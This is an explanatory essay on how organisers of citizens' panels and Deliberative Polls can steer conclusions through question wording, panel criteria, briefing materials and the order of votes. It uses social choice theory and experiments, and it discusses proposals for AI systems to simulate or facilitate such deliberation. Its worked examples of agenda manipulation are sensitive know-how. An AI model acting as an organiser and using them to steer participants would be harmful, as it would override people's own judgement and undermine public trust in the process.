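# How agendas, framing and information can be used to steer deliberative procedures

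## What a deliberative procedure is and what its organiser controls

A deliberative procedure brings a group of people together to learn about a question, discuss it and reach a conclusion. Governments and researchers treat that conclusion as the group's considered judgement, meaning what people would conclude after adequate information and reflection. The best-known form is the mini-public, a group of ordinary people, usually chosen by lottery, who study and answer a public question. *Deliberative Mini-Publics* (Farrell, Curato and colleagues, 2019) gives it two defining features: the members reach their conclusions after receiving information and discussing it openly, and they are, as far as possible, a representative subset of the wider population.

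Citizens' assemblies and citizens' panels are mini-publics, and so is the Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988. Pollsters survey a random sample, send its members balanced briefing materials and invite them to a weekend of moderated small-group discussion, where they also question competing experts. At the end the pollsters ask the original questions again. Organisers have run more than 150 of these polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*

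A deliberative procedure needs an organiser, meaning whoever sets the question, options and rules and chooses the materials, speakers and facilitators. The organiser can be a person, a public body or an AI system, and several parties often share the job.

### From commission to report

Suppose a city council is considering charging drivers to use its roads, and it puts the question to a panel of 100 residents. DemocracyNext, which publishes a guide to running citizens' assemblies, would call the council the commissioner. The council starts the process, pays for it and undertakes to respond to the result. It hires an operator, a specialist firm that recruits the members, runs the sessions and prepares the final report. DemocracyNext wants the operator to have the final say on how the process runs, so that the council stays at arm's length. The council and the firm together are the organiser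 here, and they may want different things.

The council first chooses the question. If it asks "How should the city reduce congestion?", participants can consider buses, cycle lanes and parking rules. If it asks "Should the city charge drivers to enter the centre?", they can only answer yes or no. If it asks "What is the fairest way to charge drivers?", it treats the charge as already decided. All three questions are in plain language, as DemocracyNext advises, and an official could defend each as reasonable. DemocracyNext also holds that the framing of the issue influences every other aspect of the design. In this case, the council would need traffic engineers for a question about congestion, but economists and disability groups for one about fairness.

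The choice of subject can affect who takes part. Ireland's Constitutional Convention included both politicians and randomly selected citizens. According to *Gatekeepers or Guardians?* (Saintraint, 2026), an independent member of parliament then agreed to support a minority government only if abortion was put on the agenda, and the assembly that followed included only citizens.

The organiser also controls the options, which make up the agenda together with the question and the order in which the group takes things. The council might offer no charge, a flat daily charge for entering the centre, or a charge per mile, or it might let the panel write its own proposals. A Deliberative Poll gives participants less room here because it compares their answers to the same questions asked twice, so the options have to be written before the first round. Fishkin (2018) describes spreading this power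 across an advisory committee of people with different points of view, who put together the agenda and write the briefing materials.

The operator then recruits participants, and DemocracyNext describes a two-stage lottery for doing so. The operator often sends between 10,000 and 30,000 invitations to people chosen at random, then draws the panel from those who volunteer so that it matches the population on gender, age, location and some marker of social position. The choice of criteria can change who is on the panel. Suppose 60 per cent of the city's adults drive regularly but only 40 per cent of the volunteers do. If the operator balances a panel of 100 for driving, it will have 60 drivers. If the operator balances only for age and district, it may have nearer 40, which breaks no rule. DemocracyNext advises against using too many criteria because they make the group hard to assemble, so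 an operator can always give an innocent reason for leaving one out.

Briefing materials are the documents and expert testimony that the members receive before and during discussion. In DemocracyNext's scheme, a content group of experts and stakeholders with differing views prepares them. People from the commissioner and the operator appoint this group. The suggested information kit is 50 to 200 pages long, and even 200 pages will leave out most of what there is to know about road charging. The kit might open with asthma rates beside the ring road or with what hospital cleaners on night shifts would pay to get to work, and all the figures could be correct in either version.

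Much the same applies to speakers. Farrell and colleagues want clear guidelines for choosing experts and, where nobody is plainly independent, a balance of perspectives. On contentious subjects, they consider it essential for an advisory group to vet the experts and the materials. They would also let advocates speak, provided members know that the advocates are not independent. The operator of the road panel therefore has to decide whether a transport economist who once advised a toll company is an expert or an advocate. Members can partly correct for the operator's choices if they have the right to call their own speakers, which DemocracyNext recommends. Saintraint reports that some observers worry that the chairs of Ireland's assemblies shape the outcomes through their selection of experts.

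Farrell and colleagues suggest seating seven or eight people at each discussion table with a trained facilitator, so a panel of 100 needs about 14 facilitators. The facilitator decides who speaks next, when a point is finished, and which remarks go on the flip chart. An AI system can now do parts of this work. According to DemocracyNext's *During the Assembly*, members should agree early on the values that will guide their decisions and on rules for working together. Members can then hold a facilitator to these. DemocracyNext also recommends keeping small-group discussions private to protect against lobbying and harassment, but this means few people outside the table can check what the facilitator did.

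After several weekends the panel decides. Some mini-publics use a show of hands, others a secret ballot or a jointly written statement, and the rule matters even when every opinion is already fixed. Suppose the 100 members hold these rankings:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | No charge | Flat charge | Charge per mile |
| 35 | Flat charge | Charge per mile | No charge |
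| 25 | Charge per mile | Flat charge | No charge |

If each member votes once for a favourite, "no charge" wins with 40 votes. If the operator first asks whether to charge at all, 60 members say yes. When it then asks which charge members prefer, 75 choose the flat one. If a recommendation needs 80 votes, the panel recommends nothing.

The last step is the written summary, which is sometimes drafted by the members and sometimes by the secretariat. Farrell and colleagues say that when the secretariat drafts it, members need enough scope to contribute. DemocracyNext gives members the final say over the wording of their recommendations, but the operator can still write the rest of the report, including why the panel decided as it did and how strongly the minority objected. A contributor to boasblogs, an anthropology platform, argues that the consensus in such outputs looks tidy because people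 make it tidy by clustering remarks, moderating, voting and shortening the time available. The council can adopt the recommendations it likes and ignore the others.

### Influence, framing, manipulation and capture

An organiser's choice influences the conclusion if a different choice would have changed it, whatever the motive and whether or not anyone noticed. By that standard, the operator who forgot to balance the panel for driving may have influenced the conclusion a good deal.

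Framing is narrower. It means presenting the same matter so that some considerations stand out over others. Some framing is unavoidable, because a question must have some wording, a kit must have a first page, and a panel that meets for 40 hours cannot hear everything. The council must also call its proposal something, and "congestion charge", "road pricing" and "driving tax" each emphasise a different consideration. Leaving the name out would not help, since members would supply one themselves. Because the road-charging question has no unframed version to compare with the council's, showing that the panel worked within a frame does not show that the council steered it.

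Manipulation is the deliberate steering of a conclusion by means other than giving participants good reasons. If the operator puts congestion first in the kit because it is the problem the council wants to solve, that is only framing. It would be manipulation to leave out a sound study of what the charge would cost night-shift workers because the study would lose votes. Persuasion is unavoidable and not suspicious in itself, since an expert who changes 30 minds with a good argument has done what the panel invited her to do.

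A powerful faction captures a public procedure when it uses the procedure for its own ends at the public's expense. A company that sells toll cameras might get its people into the content group, or a mayor might convene panels only on subjects where the likely answer suits her, without deceiving any participant. *What about elite manipulation in deliberative mini-publics?* (Junius, 2025), a study of the permanent citizens' body in Belgium's German-speaking region, explains why sceptics expect such manipulation. Good discussion depends on skilled facilitation, information and expert testimony, and an elite could use any of these to steer it, but removing them would leave the members with nothing to deliberate on.

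Intentions are hard to prove, and an honest organiser who frames the question badly by accident may move a panel as far as a dishonest one. It is therefore easier to assess how far an organiser could have moved the conclusion than whether anyone meant to.

### The conclusion as a stand-in for considered judgement

People go to this expense because ordinary polls record opinions on questions that respondents have had little reason to think about. One voter's view of road charging, for example, will almost never decide the outcome, so few voters study the subject. Social scientists call this rational ignorance. A mini-public gives a small sample of people a reason to study the question. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab presents the resulting changes of opinion as the conclusions the public would reach if it were better informed and more engaged.

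The changes in opinion can be large. In a London poll of January 2010, support for making members of parliament and civil servants disclose all their communications with lobbyists fell from 89 to 59 per cent. In South Korea in August 2011, support for continuing humanitarian aid to the North regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43 to 78 per cent. The Lab selected these results, and each compares opinion before and after deliberation with a single set of materials. A shift of 30 points could occur because participants learned something important or because the briefing was slanted. To find out which, a researcher would need to give different materials to a comparable sample.

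The conclusion of an actual, finite deliberation is thus a deliberative proxy, used in place of the considered judgement that nobody can observe. A prediction of what such a deliberation would conclude, made without convening anyone, is also a deliberative proxy.

### Finite deliberation as a substitute for ideal reflection

Some AI researchers want such a proxy to guide a very powerful AI. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that the AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, to the extent that those extrapolated wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes this more plainly as what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, considered all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly. Nobody can run this procedure. Yudkowsky used the word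 "spread" for cases where the extrapolation is unpredictable, intractable or random, and he thought social interaction was probably intractable to predict. If the uncertainty was too great, he wanted the AI to leave the question pending or shut down safely.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, tried to make the ideal precise in *Formalizing value extrapolation*. He imagines an emulation of a human in a hypothetical environment with enormous computing resources, and defines the extrapolated values as whatever that person eventually decides on. He did not think anyone should run an AI on this definition, but it was useful because it gave critics something exact to object to. One reader replied that the person would have to build their surroundings from scratch, and that early decisions about those surroundings could affect all the later ones. The road-charging panel's later decisions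 can be affected in the same way, but the council makes the early ones.

A finite deliberation, by contrast, has an outcome that a computer can try to predict. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) presents technology for collective deliberation as a way to align powerful institutions and AI with the will of humanity. *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), by Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, sets out the most concrete plan. Leike would first collect questions of value, such as how a chatbot should answer someone who asks about abortion. People of varied backgrounds would deliberate on them with AI assistance while developers recorded everything. The developers would then train a language model to imitate each participant, given a page or two about that person's life and convictions. Finally, copies of the model with different backgrounds would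 deliberate on a new question, and a voting or bargaining rule would turn their views into an answer.

Leike proposed the simulation because a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and an AI developer may face millions of small questions of value. He offered it as a far cheaper approximation and a practical step towards Yudkowsky's ideal, with people still taking part in the important decisions. He also saw that much would depend on the rule for combining views, and he listed as unsolved how to help simulated participants learn about an unfamiliar subject without pushing them onto one path. Under his design, an AI would write the background briefing and could also act as facilitator, so an AI system would do a good part of the organiser's job.

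An early test suggests caution about such predictions. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and rebuilt each with language-model agents, one for every participant, starting from that participant's own first answer. Shao ran a follow-up check on 98 of the groups after unblinding the results. The rate of full consensus was 34 percentage points higher among the agents than among the people when the model ran in chat mode, and 44 points higher in reasoning mode. A second check, on 45 groups matched for participation, gave almost the same gaps. Consensus among the agents was not a sign that they were right. The size of the error may differ for a question like road charging, which, unlike a logic puzzle, has no correct answer. The human rate also depended on how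 Shao chose to define consensus, ranging from 24 to 57 per cent of groups.

### Reachable outcomes

The range of outcomes an organiser could steer a group towards can be defined fairly precisely. Let G be the group and C the set of choices that the procedure's rules leave to the organiser. Each choice c in C leads the group to a conclusion f(G, c), and the reachable outcomes are all the conclusions that choices in C can produce. A real panel might reach a different conclusion on another day, so in practice an outcome counts as reachable if some choice makes it likely.

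The road-charging panel could reach four conclusions: no charge, a flat charge, a charge per mile, or no agreement. If the 100 residents would arrive at the flat charge whatever the organiser did within the rules, the conclusion is theirs. If the organiser could lead the same residents to any of the four, someone who knew what the organiser wanted could predict the result without knowing anything about the residents, so the result is evidence about the organiser. Between these extremes, the organiser might be able to choose which charge the panel backs but be unable to get it to reject charging. In that case the residents decided to support a charge but the organiser decided which one, so the panel's report overstates what the residents decided.

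A deliberation can be poor even if its set of reachable outcomes is small. If all 100 members arrived committed to the flat charge and ignored the evidence, they would back it under any choice of materials, speakers or voting rule. The set also depends on the rules and the organiser's skill, because tighter rules shrink C and a more capable organiser will find choices within C that a less capable one would miss. Researchers cannot observe the whole set, since the same people cannot deliberate afresh, so they have to estimate it from similar groups under different conditions.

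Opinions differ on how many different conclusions an organiser can usually steer a procedure towards. Some hold that an organiser who controls the agenda and the information can steer it to almost any conclusion. Defenders of mini-publics answer that good design limits the organiser's influence, and *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research for the claim that elites cannot easily manipulate mini-publics through framing. A third group, mostly in AI alignment, argues that a deliberative standard can work tolerably among humans and still break down once developers optimise an AI system to satisfy it. Their argument rests on Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once someone optimises it.

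## The view that control of the agenda decides the outcome

The best arguments that an organiser can lead a group to almost any conclusion come from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into a decision. The theory takes those preferences as fixed, so an organiser in these models gains nothing by slanting the briefing or inviting a friendly expert. She controls only which options the group votes on, and how and when it votes, but this can be enough to decide the result.

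### Three voters and three options

Suppose three members of a panel must choose between options A, B and C, and hold these rankings:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cat | C | A | B |

Ann and Cat prefer A to B, Ann and Ben prefer B to C, and Ben and Cat prefer C to A. Whatever the panel adopts, two of its three members would rather have something else. Social choice theorists call this a cycle. The panel has no Condorcet winner, meaning an option that would beat every other in a two-way vote. The term is named after the 18th-century mathematician who studied such votes.

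The organiser puts two of the options to a vote and then puts the winner against the third. She has three orders to choose from:

| First vote | Second vote | Winner if members are short-sighted | Winner if members look ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | Winner against A | A | C |
| A against C | Winner against B | B | A |
| A against B | Winner against C | C | B |

In each vote, short-sighted members choose whichever of the two options they prefer. In the first row, B beats C and then loses to A. The option that enters last always wins, so an organiser who wants A only has to introduce it last.

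Members who look ahead can upset this plan. They know that in the second vote A would beat B but lose to C, so the first vote, nominally between B and C, really decides between A and C. Ben and Cat prefer C, and it wins if Ben votes against B, his favourite. The organiser can respond by switching to the second row, where A meets C first. A would go on to beat B, while C would lose to B, so the first vote is really between A and B, and A wins. The organiser can still get any of the three outcomes, but she has to know whether the members are looking ahead, because the order that gets her A from short-sighted members gets her C from far-sighted ones.

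A different voting rule would not have made Ben's tactic pointless in every case. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that under every voting rule except dictatorship, a member can sometimes gain by misreporting a preference. Their result applies when at least three outcomes are possible, members may rank them in any order, and the rule leaves nothing to chance.

With three options, cycles are not especially common. If each of three members picked a ranking at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6 per cent, would produce one. Defenders of deliberation add that discussion makes cycles rarer. Sceptics reply that many public questions offer far more than three options.

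### Questions with several dimensions

In the late 1970s Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield studied majority voting on policies that can vary continuously in two or more respects. A road-charging scheme, for example, has a price, a share of the revenue that goes to buses, and a boundary. In McKelvey's version, each member has an ideal combination and prefers schemes closer to it. Suppose no scheme can beat or tie with every other, and members ignore how each vote affects later ones. The result, often called the chaos theorem, is that a finite series of majority votes can then lead from any scheme to any other.

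The condition that there is no stable winner usually holds. It fails when members disagree on only a single dimension, such as price, because the middle member's ideal then beats every alternative. With two dimensions and an odd number of members, a stable winner generally exists only if the other members' ideals can be paired on exactly opposite sides of one member's ideal. A slight change in one member's opinion can destroy that balance.

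Suppose the road charge raises £90 million, and representatives of three districts decide by majority vote how to divide it. Each representative votes for whatever gives their own district more. The council sets the agenda and would like to keep the money.

| Proposal | North | South | East | Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| First vote | 45 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Second vote | 88 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
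| Third vote | 0 | 1 | 3 | 86 |

North and South pass the first proposal at East's expense. North and East pass the second, and South and East pass the third. Two districts gain at every step, but by the end all three are far worse off than when they started. With several dimensions, some majority would nearly always gain from a further change, and the setter can use a different majority each time. She must also stop at the right moment, because the districts would vote to return to equal shares.

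The theorem shows that such a path exists. To use it, the council has to know what each district wants, stop the districts from making their own proposals, and hope that nobody asks where the votes are leading.

### Changing the choice and leaving the voters alone

William Riker, an American political scientist, thought these results undermined the idea that voting reveals a coherent will of the people. He also collected cases of politicians who had exploited the instability, and in *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986) he called their skill heresthetic. Unlike a persuader, who tries to change what people want, a heresthetician arranges the situation so that people's existing preferences produce a different result.

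One of Riker's cases comes from a letter by Pliny the Younger. The Roman Senate had to decide what to do with the freedmen of a consul who had died in suspicious circumstances. Some senators wanted to acquit them, some to banish them and some to execute them. Acquittal had the largest following but no majority. If the Senate had first voted on guilt, those who favoured banishment or execution would have combined against acquittal. Pliny, who wanted acquittal, insisted on a single three-way vote. His plan failed because the senator who had proposed execution withdrew his motion and joined the supporters of banishment. Both sides tried to get the outcome they wanted without changing anyone's view of the freedmen.

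The road-charging panel is in much the same position as the Senate. "No charge", with its 40 supporters, wins a single three-way vote unless the 35 who want a flat charge and the 25 who want a charge per mile combine. An organiser could also divide the 60 who favour charging by adding a dimension, for example by asking the panel to settle at the same time whether cameras may store number plates. Some of the 60 may care more about privacy than traffic, and they might now vote with the 40 who oppose charging. If she raises the cameras in order to split the majority, she is manipulating the panel, even though privacy is a good reason to worry about a charging scheme.

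### The flying club and the laboratory

The economist Charles Plott and the lawyer Michael Levine tested agenda control on a large flying club they belonged to, which was to decide the size and make-up of its aircraft fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. They recount in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) that earlier meetings had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and that members held strong and conflicting opinions about those that remained. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda.

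A meeting cannot vote on several hundred fleets in pairs, so someone has to sort them into sets and ask the members to eliminate one set at a time. Levine and Plott (1975), in *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, claimed that this sorting does much to determine what a group chooses, and that its effect is regular enough to model mathematically. They offered the club's decision and several series of laboratory experiments as evidence.

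Grouping can change the outcome even where there is no cycle. On the road-charging panel, the flat charge is a Condorcet winner because it beats no charge by 60 to 40 and a charge per mile by 75 to 25. An organiser who wants the charge per mile can first ask the panel to accept or reject the flat charge. If members vote for it only when it is their first choice, they reject it by 65 to 35. She then asks them to choose between a charge per mile and no charge, and the charge per mile wins by 60 to 40. It is the first choice of only a quarter of the members, and the other three-quarters prefer the flat charge to it.

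The 40 opponents of charging could have prevented this by voting for the flat charge, their second choice. To see that they needed to, they would have had to know roughly how everyone else ranked the options. A show of hands on all three at the start would probably have been enough. In a club with a few hundred possible fleets and one evening to choose, members would be much less likely to work out where each vote leads.

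Plott and Levine claimed only that it appears possible "within a range of circumstances" to control a decision through the agenda alone, and they wrote that nobody yet knew how wide that range was. Their experiments had severely restricted conversation, and several theories and some related experiments suggested that the agenda would matter less as members talked more. Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978), in *Communication and Agenda Influence*, therefore built a setting meant to encourage discussion, which they called the chocolate pizza design. The agenda was still a predominant factor in what the groups chose, which is evidence against the idea that talking is enough to protect a group. The experiment did not test the effect of the weeks of learning that a mini-public also gives its members, during which their preferences may change.

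Plott returned to the problem almost 40 years later with Brian Merlob. In *Mechanism Design with Public Goods* (2017), a group of ten people has to choose one of 15 options. An administrator, who knows something about what each person wants, can split the group into two subcommittees and decide who sits on each, who chairs it, and which options it considers. He cannot remove options from the overall list, pay anyone or dictate the choice. Each subcommittee picks one option by majority, and the whole group then votes between the two.

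The same method could work on the road-charging panel. The organiser puts all 25 supporters of the charge per mile into a working group with 15 supporters of the flat charge, and asks the group which charge is better. The group backs the charge per mile by 25 to 15. The other working group looks at ways to manage without a charge. When the full panel meets, the flat charge is no longer on the ballot, and the charge per mile wins by 60 to 40.

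In the experiments, the groups tended to choose whichever option the administrator had targeted. Participants thought the procedure was fair, but Plott and Merlob suspected that they might strongly reject it if they understood its purpose. Participants' satisfaction with a process is therefore weak evidence that nobody steered it. Plott and Merlob also stressed that the method depends on keeping the subcommittees apart so that members cannot coordinate.

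An organiser may gain from setting the agenda even when theory predicts that she cannot. Fischbacher and Schudy (2020), in *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, studied committees of three who voted on three separate proposals. Each proposal gave a different member six points and took two points from each of the other two, so everyone would finish two points ahead if all three passed. In theory, purely selfish members should still reject everything. Nobody has a reason to help with the last proposal, so promises of help in return for earlier votes are worthless, and the order of the proposals should not matter.

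The experiment used 225 subjects, who could not communicate. In some sessions a computer set the order of proposals at random, and in others one member of each committee, the chair, chose it. Many members voted for other people's early proposals in the hope of a favour later, which made the early places valuable. Chairs gained by moving their own proposals forward, particularly when everyone could see how each person had voted. Members whose proposals came last sometimes punished the chair by withholding support, but not enough to stop the practice. Chairs did, however, return favours more often than other members.

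### How far strategic voting protects a group

Members might be able to resist the agenda setter if they knew each other's preferences and thought several votes ahead. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) uses an example that captures much of the economic argument about this possibility. Three voters choose among four policies, Z is the status quo, and an agenda setter who has no vote wants W.

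| Person | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Voter 1 | Z, W, X, Y |
| Voter 2 | X, Y, Z, W |
| Voter 3 | Y, Z, W, X |
| Agenda setter | W, X, Y, Z |

All three voters prefer the status quo to W. If they are short-sighted, the setter can still get W adopted by proposing Y, then X, then W, since each beats the policy before it by two votes to one.

Far-sighted voters do better if the setter has to announce a fixed list of proposals in advance. Kenneth Shepsle and Barry Weingast showed in 1984 that she can then obtain only policies that the status quo, Z, does not "cover". Z covers W if a majority prefers Z to W and every policy that beats Z also beats W. Only Y beats Z, and Y also beats W, so she cannot obtain W. The best she can get is X. She proposes it first and Y second. Two of the voters prefer Z to X, but all the voters know that if they reject X, Y will beat Z in the next vote. Since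 a majority prefers X to Y, X passes.

This limit on the setter depends on the form of the agenda. Shepsle and Weingast considered amendment agendas, in which each new proposal is voted on against the winner of the previous vote. In *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987) pointed out that legislatures, including the US Congress, often use other kinds. When they included every type of agenda common in parliamentary practice, they found that the setter had more influence, even over strategic voters.

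Suppose the setter takes the same four policies and first asks the three voters to accept or reject W. If they reject it, they vote on whether to accept X, and if they reject that too, they choose between Y and Z. Far-sighted voters work backwards from the last vote. Y would beat Z, so rejecting X means getting Y, and a majority prefers X to Y. Rejecting W therefore means getting X, and a majority prefers W to X. The voters accept W in the first vote, although all three would rather have kept Z.

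Ali and colleagues asked what happens if the setter chooses each proposal after seeing the previous vote instead of publishing a list. This gives her more flexibility, but she can no longer commit to a later proposal that she might not want to make when the time comes. Voters can also still anticipate her plans. Suppose she has three rounds and starts from Z. In the final round, she will propose the policy she likes best among those a majority prefers to the one then in place. She will propose Y if Z is in place, X if Y is in place, and W if X is in place.

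The setter opens with Y. If the voters accept it, they move to X and then W in the remaining two rounds. If they reject it, they stay at Z and then move to Y and X. The first vote is therefore a choice between finishing at W and finishing at X. Voters 1 and 3 prefer W, so they vote for Y, even though voter 1 likes Y least. All three voters would gain from a binding agreement to keep Z, but they never get to vote on one. Whatever they do in the first round, the setter can make another proposal that some majority will accept.

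More generally, Ali and colleagues show that, given enough rounds, the setter gets her favourite policy from any starting point if and only if the problem is "manipulable". A problem is manipulable if, for every policy except her favourite, there is another that both she and a majority prefer. When policies are points in a space, as in McKelvey's model, problems with three or more dimensions are almost always manipulable. The setter succeeds in these even if the voters largely agree with each other and her ideal policy is far from all of theirs. Problems about dividing money are also manipulable, and under majority rule they take at most three rounds.

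An organiser has less control when the problem has only one dimension. Suppose the panel is choosing only the price of a flat charge, the middle member wants £5 and the organiser wants £12. If £8 is already in place, a majority will reject anything higher and the organiser will not propose anything lower, so the price stays at £8. If the fallback were no charge, and members judged prices by their distance from their ideals, a majority would accept almost £10, nearly £2 more than she gets with £8 in place. She could also bundle the price with further questions until there are three dimensions. Ali and colleagues find that even a question already settled in her favour can be used for this.

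These conclusions rest on strong assumptions. Only the setter may make proposals, she and the voters all know each other's preferences, and the process must end after a limited number of rounds. Earlier models suggest that the setter's power would shrink sharply if negotiations could continue indefinitely, and Ali and colleagues conclude that she would benefit from inventing a deadline if there is none. A citizens' panel has a deadline because its members go home after the last weekend. Its facilitator may also write the next question after seeing the last show of hands, as the setter does in the model. But she is not the only proposer if members can put forward their own options and get a vote on them.

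### Closing off the agenda may help lobbyists

One response is to look for settings in which the order of votes cannot change the result. This requires a Condorcet winner, which far-sighted voters will choose whatever order the setter picks. In *No Way Out*, Anesi and Yu (2025) argue that this protection has a drawback. They study a committee that repeatedly chooses a policy and learns about each one by trying it. They show that if the agenda cannot affect the committee's choices, an interest group can never lose by pushing its preferred policy.

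Suppose a standing panel tries one traffic scheme each year. Left alone, it would choose scheme 2 in the first year and scheme 1 in the second and third. If a lobby that wants scheme 1 imposes it in the first year, this might backfire, because the panel will learn about scheme 1 before trying scheme 2 and might then choose a third scheme it would never otherwise have considered.

If the panel always has a Condorcet winner, this cannot happen. Scheme 2 was the winner in the first year, so it beat every other scheme, and the panel has since learned nothing new about any scheme except scheme 1. In the second year the panel must therefore choose scheme 1 or scheme 2. If it chooses scheme 1 again, the lobby has its two years of scheme 1. If it chooses scheme 2, it enters the third year knowing exactly what it would have known without the lobby, and chooses scheme 1 as before. Either way, the lobby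 gets at least two years of scheme 1.

Where the agenda does matter, lobbying can leave the lobby worse off. Anesi and Yu construct an example in which a committee of three chooses among one safe policy and two risky ones. Without interference, the committee tries one risky policy in the first period and adopts the other, the lobby's favourite, in every later period. If the lobby forces its favourite through in the first period, the committee then switches permanently to the safe policy.

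Anesi and Yu conclude from this that every policy-making environment of the kind they model is open to manipulation. Their conclusion is limited because they assume that the lobby has some way to push a policy through. They show that the lobby benefits if it succeeds, but do not consider how hard it is to succeed. They also assume that members learn only about the policy they have just tried, and that a member's ranking of two policies depends only on what the committee thinks of those two. The argument applies to permanent bodies that return to the same question, but not to a panel that meets once and disbands, which makes no later choices from which the lobby could gain or lose. Even for permanent bodies, it is no reason to leave the agenda open, since a committee can be vulnerable to its chair and to lobbyists at once.

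### What good deliberation needs, and who provides it

In all these models, the members know what they want before they meet. Members of a mini-public often do not, and part of the reason for convening one is to help them decide what they think. Critics of government by lottery, including the political theorists Landa and Pevnick, and Umbers, argue that this gives an elite more ways to influence the outcome. In their view, the features that make good deliberation possible also create opportunities to capture it.

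People chosen by lot usually arrive without specialist knowledge, staff or experience of running meetings. They need someone to narrow an unmanageable subject to a few questions, explain the evidence and keep the discussion fair. An elected politician who distrusts a briefing can ask her party's researchers for another, and she may have years to learn which officials slant their advice, while a panel member has only a few weekends. Panel members are also expected to be open to persuasion, and people who are ready to change their minds for a good argument can be swayed by a misleading selection of good arguments.

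This argument shows that there are opportunities to steer a procedure, but not how often people take them or how much they gain. How much wording, scope and briefing materials influence real panels is an empirical question.

The political theorist Samuel Bagg shares much of this worry but still sees a use for random selection. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2022), he warns that having more people take part more directly in more decisions does not by itself prevent elite capture. He argues that most current proposals give randomly chosen citizens the work of a legislature, which is so open-ended that it leaves wide discretion to the people who set the agenda and run the sessions. He would rather give these citizens the narrower task of oversight, where elites have fewer opportunities for capture.

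Under that approach, the city might ask 100 residents whether officials broke the purchasing rules when they bought the cameras, rather than asking them to design a road charge. That question has two possible answers, and majority preferences cannot cycle over two options. Someone would still have to decide which contracts the residents examined.

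## The view that well-run deliberation limits the organiser

Defenders of deliberation question the assumption that members' preferences are fixed and may conflict in any pattern. Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy*, accept the impossibility results but argue that discussion can create the conditions for a meaningful group decision. After talking a problem through, people may still want different things but agree on what the dispute is about. If they do, the cycles that an agenda setter exploits become less likely. Other defenders point to rules that limit the organiser's means of steering, or argue that people chosen by lot are hard to corrupt.

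### Preferences with a single peak

Suppose the road-charging panel lines up its options by how much traffic each would remove: no charge, then the flat charge, then the charge per mile. A member's preferences are single-peaked on this line if she has one favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it in either direction. A member with single-peaked preferences who favours no charge must put the flat charge second, while one who favours the flat charge may rank the other two either way. Only the two rankings that put the flat charge last are not single-peaked.

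A group's preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged on one line so that every member likes options less the further they lie to either side of that member's favourite. No such line exists for Ann, Ben and Cat, whose rankings produced the cycle, because whichever option goes in the middle, one of them ranks it last.

The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that a single-peaked group with an odd number of members always has a Condorcet winner. It is the favourite of the middle member when the members are arranged from left to right by their favourites. Against any option further right, the middle member and everyone to her left vote for it, since the rival is further from their own favourites in the same direction, and together they are a majority. Any option further left loses for the same reason. The road-charging panel has an even number of members, but the 50th and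 51st both favour the flat charge, so it wins.

Members of such a group also have less reason to vote tactically. Suppose five members each name a price for the charge, and the panel adopts the middle one. If they want £2, £4, £5, £7 and £12 and name those prices, the charge is £5. The member who wants £2 gains nothing by naming zero, because the middle price would still be £5. She can change the result only by naming more than £5, which would raise the charge. Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem does not apply here because it assumes that members may rank the options in any order.

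If the organiser puts the options to the vote two at a time, the flat charge wins in every order. McKelvey and Schofield's chaotic paths also disappear, since they need more than one dimension. But the voting rule still matters. Even though the panel's preferences were already single-peaked, the organiser got the charge per mile adopted by first asking members to accept or reject the flat charge.

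### How discussion could produce a shared line

*Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) describes the process in three steps, using the choice of an energy source as an example. Participants first settle on what is at stake, such as the trade-off between cost and the environment. They then learn where each option falls on that trade-off. Coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. Finally, each participant picks a favourite and ranks the other options by their distance from it. Someone who cares most about the environment ranks wind first, then gas, then coal, while someone worried about bills may rank them in the reverse order.

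List and colleagues call agreement on the dimension "meta-agreement". It is a much weaker condition than unanimity, since the environmentalist and the bill-payer share it yet disagree about every pair of options. Riker accepted that a common view of the dimension would guarantee a coherent outcome, but he expected such a view only on minor issues. List and colleagues reply that an issue can be important without having received much public attention.

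### The evidence from nine Deliberative Polls

List and colleagues tested the idea on nine Deliberative Polls, covering 13 issues, in which participants ranked three to five options. Large groups are rarely perfectly single-peaked, so they measured how close each group came by finding the largest share of participants whose rankings fit one line. For Ann, Ben and Cat the share is two-thirds, the lowest possible with three options if nobody ranks any of them equally. With four options it can be as low as a third.

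On average, the share rose by 10 percentage points between the first questionnaire and the last. The rise depended on how much public attention the issue had received beforehand:

| Earlier public attention | Issues | Average share before | Change, all participants | Change, better informed | Change, less informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 49% | +14 points | +21 points | +13 points |
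| Moderate | 3 | 31% | +12 points | +13 points | +10 points |
| High | 3 | 75% | −1 point | +8 points | −11 points |

The last two columns cover only the ten issues with enough factual questions to divide participants by how much they knew at the end.

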